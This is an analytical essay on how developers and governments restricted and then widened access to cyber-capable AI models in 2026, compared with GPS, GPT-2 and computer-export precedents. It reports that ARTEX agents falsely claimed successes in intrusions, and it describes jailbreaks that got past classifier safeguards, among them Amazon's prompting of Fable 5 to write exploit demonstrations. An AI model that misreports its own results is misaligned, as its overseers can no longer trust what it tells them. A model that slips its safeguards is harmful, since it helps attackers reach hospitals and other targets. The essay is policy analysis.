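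In March 1996 President Clinton announced that he intended to end Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal, within ten years, giving the military time to prepare. From 2000 the president would decide each year whether to continue it. Clinton ended it on 1 May 2000. He cited assessments that this would have "minimal impact on national security", and said that the United States had demonstrated it could deny GPS signals region by region. The military could therefore block the civilian signal around a battlefield without affecting drivers and ships elsewhere. Civilian receivers became up to ten times as accurate overnight. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signal.

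### Why only one condition was met

The American military could meet the GPS condition by itself. It needed a way to block a signal within one region, and it could test this on its own equipment. Congress's condition in 1946 required the agreement of a hostile government, and the law did not define how effective or enforceable the safeguards had to be.

The GPS task also stayed much the same while the military worked on it. Civilian receivers improved, but they all needed the same faint signal, which jamming could block. The military was looking for a defence that did not depend on the enemy's skill. It also had a target date, and after 2000 the GPS restriction could continue only if the president decided each year to keep it, whereas the restriction under the 1946 Act stayed in place if nobody acted.

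The military's success was probably only one reason the restriction ended. The Coast Guard's corrections had already made the restriction less useful, and businesses wanted better accuracy. Clinton could also have reversed the decision if it had gone badly, because the satellites then in orbit could still add the errors. A developer can similarly restore restrictions on a model that runs on its own computers, but not on one whose weights it has published.

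A requirement that hospitals worldwide be ready for a new AI model is closer to the 1946 condition, because it depends on thousands of organisations the developer does not control. Anthropic and OpenAI have made wider access depend mainly on safeguards and identity checks, which are easier conditions to meet because a developer can build both itself.

### OpenAI's cyber models in 2026

OpenAI restricted a series of increasingly capable models during 2026, so readers can check whether it released older capabilities as new ones arrived. The series began in February with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that customers who verified their identity could use the model for security work that automated safeguards might otherwise interrupt. *Cyber Safety* adds that the company could send other users' suspicious requests to an older model, GPT-5.2.

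The table shows who first received each model's fullest cyber capabilities.

| Announced in 2026 | Model | First recipients of its fullest cyber capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Verified users, with an invitation-only programme for those needing more |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
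| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved customers in Daybreak Red |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | A small group of testers |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected customers within Daybreak Red |

OpenAI initially planned to widen access. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Later in April, the company opened it to vetted federal, state and local government bodies. Its head of national security policy said that OpenAI should not be the only one deciding who gets its tools (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Yet in September OpenAI gave Astra's full cyber capabilities only to a small group, which Fortune (2026) describes as people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the American government.

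Approved customers did receive older models as newer ones appeared. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer safeguards for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for tasks such as building exploits. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer on the day it restricted GPT-6 Cyber to a few of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber had first appeared about three months earlier. OpenAI also extended early access to Astra, through Daybreak Blue, to more organisations and to individual researchers.

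The public received newer general models, but not older models' offensive capabilities. In August OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it was built on, completed 1.5%, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 2.0%. OpenAI designed the test and chose difficult, risky requests, so the figures do not apply to ordinary security work. But they show that almost all the advanced capability was available only under the strictest checks.

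OpenAI often restricted what a model would help with as much as how capable it was. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Someone could therefore use the latest public model for years without getting the kind of help that vetted customers had in May 2026. Approved defenders get access through a rolling release, and OpenAI has announced no end to the restriction for everyone else.

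Defenders in the lower tier object to these limits. High refusal rates were already a common problem in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers complained in November that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The limits may therefore be slowing some defensive work. OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem with a separate Daybreak Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure and a $1 billion programme to support them.

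OpenAI's conditions for widening access do not include any level of readiness in society. In May the company expected to broaden access as it got better at verifying users, limiting what they could target and detecting misuse. In September it wanted to be confident that Astra had "the right calibration", according to Fortune. These conditions become harder to meet as models improve. OpenAI wrote that the models after Astra "will demand more of us", and in April it had predicted that future models would need more extensive protections. The restricted product also changes over time, because in OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, approved customers reach the restricted tier through an alias for the company's "most advanced" cyber models.

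Throughout, OpenAI restricted models without waiting for proof that they were dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that in February the company applied its strictest cyber safeguards so far, although it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex could fully automate attacks. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it tightened its controls before it knew. Later tests found that Astra had, so the precaution was justified in this case. But a company that restricts every model whose danger it cannot rule out will also restrict some harmless ones, and it will take longer to find out which ones they are.

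The sequence continued into December 2026. In November, OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Cyber would reach all Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks. On 1 December, AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than the one GPT-6 Cyber is based on. The expansion OpenAI announced in November gave more vetted customers access to older models, but customers still had to be vetted.

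### Why lasting restrictions become more invasive

A simple calculation shows how quickly falling costs could widen the enforcement of a permanent ban. Suppose that the cost of training an equivalent model falls tenfold every two years, roughly as Mosaic claimed for GPT-3. If the first model cost *C*₀, the cost of matching it after *t* years is:

*C*ₜ = *C*₀ × 10^(−*t*/2)

A model that cost $100 million would cost $1 million to match after four years and $10,000 after eight. A government could at first supervise only a few companies with huge computing clusters, but it would eventually have to watch small businesses and then hobbyists. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. Limits on chip exports would not stop someone from putting eight gaming chips in a basement.

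Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, write that a government would need the power to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones, probably through licences that let officials decide which models developers could release. They ask supporters of such a regime to say in advance where they would stop, for instance whether they would require approval for every release or restrict where AI researchers could travel. They expect governments to demand more power as models improve if no limits are stated. They also think a single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the regime, and that society would then be badly hurt if it had not prepared in other ways.

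Their own historical example shows that escalation can be reversed. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that products include a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The events of June 2026 are also mixed evidence, because the government took drastic powers over AI releases within days but did not keep using them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

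A limited delay would need much less enforcement than a permanent ban. At the same rate of falling costs, matching a $100 million model would still cost about $42 million after nine months and $32 million after a year. Few organisations could afford that, so even if a government always restricted the newest models, it would have a similar number of developers to supervise each year, whereas under a permanent ban the number would keep growing. How invasive a restriction becomes therefore depends on how long each capability stays restricted.

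Toner makes this distinction herself. When she questions people who call for nonproliferation, she often finds that they only want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders have time to adapt, which she considers close to her own view. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing models before release could help by giving defenders more time, if governments did it well.

High training costs keep a capability from attackers only until somebody publishes the weights of an equivalent model. If that happens before the wait ends, the restriction no longer keeps the capability from them either. To prevent this, a government would also have to control open-weight developers, including Chinese companies outside American law. A rolling restriction therefore stays limited only if its delay is no longer than the diffusion lag, or if every leading developer agrees to wait.

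Even voluntary restrictions can become more demanding for the people who receive access. In April OpenAI warned that customers who wanted it to keep no record of their requests might face limits. From June, individual users of its most permissive models had to adopt stronger account security, and from September every individual Daybreak account needed a hardware security key. By November, OpenAI's programming interface by default accepted requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. These rules affect only people who choose to apply for access, so they are far milder than surveillance of the public. OpenAI tightened them because models became more dangerous, whereas Toner's argument concerns models becoming cheaper. A rolling restriction could therefore grow more intrusive even if its delay stayed short.

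Governments or developers could keep the delay from growing by copying the GPS directive. For example, the restriction on a named model would end after nine months unless those who wanted to renew it published evidence for doing so and set a new date. But such a rule could end a restriction while hospitals were still unprepared, because nobody had produced the evidence in time.

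## How restrictions are lifted before defences catch up

A restriction can also end before hospitals are ready for reasons other than an expiry date. Competitors may reach the same capability, or somebody may publish an equivalent model that anyone can download. The developer may be losing customers, or may adopt a condition for release that does not depend on society's defences. The first two pressures had already appeared in 2019, when OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2.

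### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. Some researchers thought this was a sensible precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026). In May OpenAI switched to a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the risks in between. The version with 355 million parameters came out that month, the one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November.

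The delay worked only as long as everyone else who could build the model also held back. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of the full GPT-2 model and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days after OpenAI released its third version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and argued that withholding it made little sense when others could train one too. OpenAI released its own full model nearly eleven weeks later.

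When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A survey by researchers at Cornell University had found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already available, with scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. Defences were still weak, as OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company said was not accurate enough to rely on alone. OpenAI in effect applied a marginal-risk standard, because it released the model when withholding it no longer achieved much.

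Lifting the restriction does not seem to have done much harm. The feared misuse had not appeared by November, so the original restriction may have been stricter than necessary. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted by The Decoder, thought at the time that staged release was not very useful for work that others could replicate so easily, but that it might set a precedent. Developers mostly chose instead to test new models, add safeguards and then sell access to them, and Anthropic eventually did the same with its Mythos models.

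### Limits on computer exports

The American government relaxed its export limits on fast computers in the 1990s for a similar reason. These computers can help design nuclear weapons and break codes, so companies needed a licence to sell them to many countries. The government measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1994 it raised its threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. Two years later it divided countries into four groups for export. The table shows the fastest computer that companies could sell without a licence to civilian buyers in the third group, which included China, India and Russia. The first date is when the limit took effect, and the others are when the president announced an increase.

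| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Ordinary computers were improving at a similar rate. A separate rule from 1997 made companies notify the government before selling these countries anything faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and any increase in that figure had to wait six months for Congress. In 1999, while an increase was still waiting, Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop computer was fast enough to fall under the controls.

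US officials set export limits on computers mainly by judging which machines they could still keep from foreign buyers. A Stanford University study commissioned by the government had concluded that computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) were already too widely available to control, and that 7,000-MTOPS machines would be by 1997. Congress's auditors complained in 1998 that the study had not assessed what countries of concern could do with such computers. In 2000 they called the whole control system ineffective, partly because a buyer could link several slower machines together.

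The government therefore raised the limits without establishing that the United States was ready for its rivals to have faster computers. But keeping the old limits would not have made the country any readier, and would have stopped American companies from selling machines that foreign buyers could get elsewhere or assemble themselves. The government still restricted the fastest computers, so each increase moved the restriction to newer machines rather than ending it.

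### From Project Glasswing to a public model

Anthropic came under the same pressures within weeks of announcing Mythos Preview. It had planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model before offering Mythos-class models widely. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It said it would make them generally available once it had developed "far stronger safeguards", but it also expected many companies to have equally capable models soon. By the time of that statement, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

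In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that the American government had resisted an earlier plan to add 70, and that at least one group had got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Each new partner can repair its own software, but also gives intruders another possible way to reach Mythos.

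On 9 June, 18 days after writing that no company had adequate safeguards, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has safeguards against dangerous uses, while Mythos 5, initially for Glasswing partners, has the cyber safeguards removed. Anthropic said it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were now "robust enough for a general release".

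The most important of these safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor each conversation. If one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by training another on its answers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside researchers in a bug bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, a technique that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. AISI made some progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic also began recording all use of Mythos-class models and keeping the records for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

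Anthropic published test results for the safeguards but no evidence that defenders had repaired enough software. This was consistent with the condition it had set in April, which concerned the model's safeguards even though the restriction was meant to give defenders time.

Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks called the release of Claude Fable 5 partly competitive, "plain and simple", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). He also thought it would help defenders, because a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry. But Fable 5's classifiers blocked requests to find vulnerabilities, which are useful to both attackers and defenders, so most defenders did not get the capability he had in mind.

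Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". A company that wanted only to give defenders more time would have had no reason to hurry. But the hurry does not prove that revenue was the main reason, because a quick release also brought benefits unrelated to hacking, such as faster programming and scientific research.

### The suspension in June

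The release lasted three days. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's statement quoted by Willison (2026), the American government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past the safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests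 more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day.

The government reversed a release because of a weakness in the safeguards, then allowed it again after the company fixed it. Neither decision depended on how much software defenders had patched in the meantime. The episode also shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a closed model.

It also led Anthropic to propose an industry standard for judging jailbreaks. The standard would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion measures marginal risk, so a jailbreak would score lower once attackers could download an equally capable model. That makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. But if developers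 used the scores to decide whether a model was safe to sell, the same safeguards would look more adequate as open-weight models improved.

### Tools that return only patches

In August, Anthropic began giving defenders some of Mythos 5's abilities without letting them talk to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the greatest danger, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. The risk is much lower if users receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert.

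From 21 August, business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their code through Claude Security. The tool lists each flaw with its type, severity and a suggested fix, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic also started working with security companies to build the model into products that hospitals and utilities already use. It offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

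This arrangement directly helps society's defences improve, unlike a public model with cyber uses blocked. It also helps defenders who cannot prepare without the restricted model. But a list of flaws can also help an attacker. Anthropic intends customers to scan only code they own, and it monitors for abuse. If someone got around those controls and scanned a widely used open-source program, they could learn about flaws that its maintainers had not repaired. They could then ask an open-weight model to exploit those flaws, as Epoch AI asked GLM-5.3 to do with flaws in Firefox.

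### Wider access in autumn

Anthropic promised in June that its safeguards would block fewer harmless requests. It was under pressure to do so. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the blocks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). With the models Anthropic released on 1 September, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks per session.

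Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November Fable 5.2 reduced cybersecurity blocks by about another 60% compared with Fable 5.1. For a user who benefited fully from both changes, 100 blocks would have fallen to 40 and then to 16. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, which is possible if the classifiers have become better at recognising harmless requests. But the number of blocks would also fall if the classifiers missed more attacks, so the drop alone doesn't establish the reason.

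The unrestricted version, Mythos 5.2, remained directly available only to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, cyber defenders and life scientists can apply through separate verification programmes. Unvetted business customers can use the model indirectly through Claude Security. Prices start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

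Anthropic also loosened its rules on keeping records. In June it had said it would require records of all use of Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days. In November it let eligible customers in its cyber programme keep an existing arrangement under which it stored nothing, until it could offer a system that monitors records on the customer's own computers. These customers had passed vetting, but Anthropic would find it harder to investigate if someone stole one of their accounts.

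For each main step, the table shows how many open-source flaws, of any severity, Anthropic listed as patched at the nearest available date.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Stated basis | Flaws patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | About 150 more organisations get Mythos Preview | They maintain important systems | 97 (22 May) |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, with cyber uses blocked | Safeguards are robust enough | 97 (22 May) |
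| 1 July | The public regains Fable 5 | A new classifier blocks the reported jailbreak | No new count |
| 21 August | Business customers get Mythos 5 scans | Users receive only findings and fixes | 421 (around the end of August) |
| November | Vetted applicants get Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic has checked who they are | 629 (2 November) |

Patching improved between May and November, but reporting grew faster, so the number of reported flaws without a recorded patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. If access had depended on clearing that backlog, Anthropic would have had to tighten access over this period. The condition would also have been a poor one, since many of the reports concern minor problems and other companies' models can find the same flaws.

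### Safeguards in place of readiness

Making release depend on safeguards has a good justification. If Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does, releasing it to the public does not lengthen the exposed period, so hospitals do not need better defences first. Biologists can use it to analyse data, and companies can use it to update old software, without waiting years for every hospital to replace its equipment. The developer can also update its classifiers as it discovers new attacks.

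All of this depends on the safeguards continuing to work. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and expensive, and to detect them before anyone can use them widely. Even a very good classifier needs that detection as a backup. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. That many attempts would be easy to notice, though, and a single answer may be of little use in an attack that has many steps.

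Other developers' safeguards may be weaker. According to The Next Web, the non-profit FAR.AI tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. An attacker can choose whichever capable model is easiest to misuse, so the best-protected company's results are a poor guide to the risk from the whole industry.

Open-weight models are the greatest weakness in this approach. In SaferAI's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused offensive cyber tasks so consistently that the testers could not finish measuring its skill, while GLM-5.2 refused none. Even if Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 to refuse, users could have undone that training. Just Security therefore argues that safeguards can work as a strategy only if every model with dangerous capabilities has them, including Chinese open-weight models, and that this would take regulation and negotiation.

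The same safeguards can hold defenders back. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. A defender who cannot get help from a closed model may turn to an open-weight one, which attackers can also use.

Safeguards therefore determine whether a company can sell a particular model without helping attackers much, but what happens when attackers get the capability from somewhere else depends on readiness. A successful release of Fable 5 would be good evidence about its classifiers, but it could not show that hospitals were prepared for an open-weight model of the same strength.

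### Exploitation in the first half of 2026

One way to judge whether access widened too early is to check whether attackers exploited more flaws afterwards. For the first half of 2026, the answer depends on the source. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws newly known to have been exploited, 10% more than in the previous six months. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) counts 215, up 34% from the first half of 2025. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 239, compared with 82 on the American government's list. Rapid7 (2026) counts 40 for the second quarter alone, down from 45 a year earlier.

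Each organisation watches different products and requires different evidence of an attack, so their totals are not comparable. They more consistently found that the number of published flaws grew much faster than the number exploited. Garrity found that publications rose by 45% from one half-year to the next, and Rapid7 found that the number of severe flaws published doubled in a year. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

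There were some signs that attackers had become faster. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication also fell, from about 29% to 23%. If AI had given many attackers a supply of zero-days, that share should probably have risen, although investigators may not yet have noticed the most recent cases.

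Garrity also looked for attacks on flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 (1.3%), about the same proportion as for all flaws, and one of 126 published flaws from Anthropic's scans. These figures suggest that the flaws defenders found with AI were not unusually useful to attackers. They are weak evidence about whether attackers themselves used AI, because someone can use a model to exploit a flaw that a person found years ago.

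None of these figures is a good test of Anthropic's decisions, because they end on 30 June, when Fable 5 had been available to the public for only three days. The first-half data are more useful as a baseline for what followed.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

By mid-November, VulnCheck knew of 1,363 exploited flaws among about 100,000 published in 2026, according to CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026). It had counted 495 in the first half of the year. If the two counts are comparable, which they may not be, attackers exploited new flaws more than twice as fast from July onward. In both counts, about 1.4% of published flaws had been exploited.

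There is more direct evidence of attackers using AI. In July somebody using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free tool in which AI agents plan and carry out an intrusion after a person sets the goal. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that attackers have used it against banks, hospitals, governments and energy companies since at least August. In South Korea, attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions. In another campaign, attackers compromised a backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

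Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reports that intrusions using ARTEX, an AI offensive framework, surged in October and that the number of servers running it rose sharply in early November. Its creator removed the original in October because of the abuse, but more than 130 variants were already circulating. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that a survey of the internet found 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX control panel. Some of these machines may not have been used in attacks, and the agents still often failed or reported successes that had not happened.

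The attackers mostly relied on Chinese models. The FBI analysed ARTEX systems under attackers' control and found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common, because they were capable, cheap and showed no obvious safeguards when the user described the work as security testing. Attackers also used Claude in the South Korean campaign, but this does not show that Fable 5 contributed, because Anthropic had been selling less capable Claude models for years.

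The attacks also did not require the skills that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Microsoft found that ARTEX used existing tools and techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). In one case, the attackers guessed passwords, with more than 151,000 failed logins, and gained privileged access in under three hours. In another, an agent found login secrets in public code and was taking data five minutes later. Clearing the backlog of unpatched flaws would not have stopped either attack. Stronger login requirements would have made the first harder, and the second needed only a search for exposed secrets.

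ARTEX appeared in July, the same month that Fable 5 returned, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, so the timing does not identify a cause. Attackers might have become more active because of the free tool, because of cheaper models, or for reasons unrelated to AI. Given the FBI's findings, Anthropic's releases are unlikely to be the main cause of the ARTEX attacks, but those findings do not cover attackers who used other tools or hid their systems better.

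Some officials and security experts blamed defenders' hurried patching for several large outages in November, which affected flights, banking and email. Microsoft repaired more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Only one of the outages, at the National Security Agency, had a publicly confirmed link to a flaw found with AI, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Microsoft said its own outage had nothing to do with AI or cybersecurity, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug.

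Readiness can also decline for reasons unrelated to AI models. The American cybersecurity agency CISA lost more than 1,000 employees from January 2025 onwards, and the administration proposed cutting its programmes by $700 million. A government that expected defences to improve steadily while access to AI widened would have failed to anticipate the loss of staff needed to organise them.
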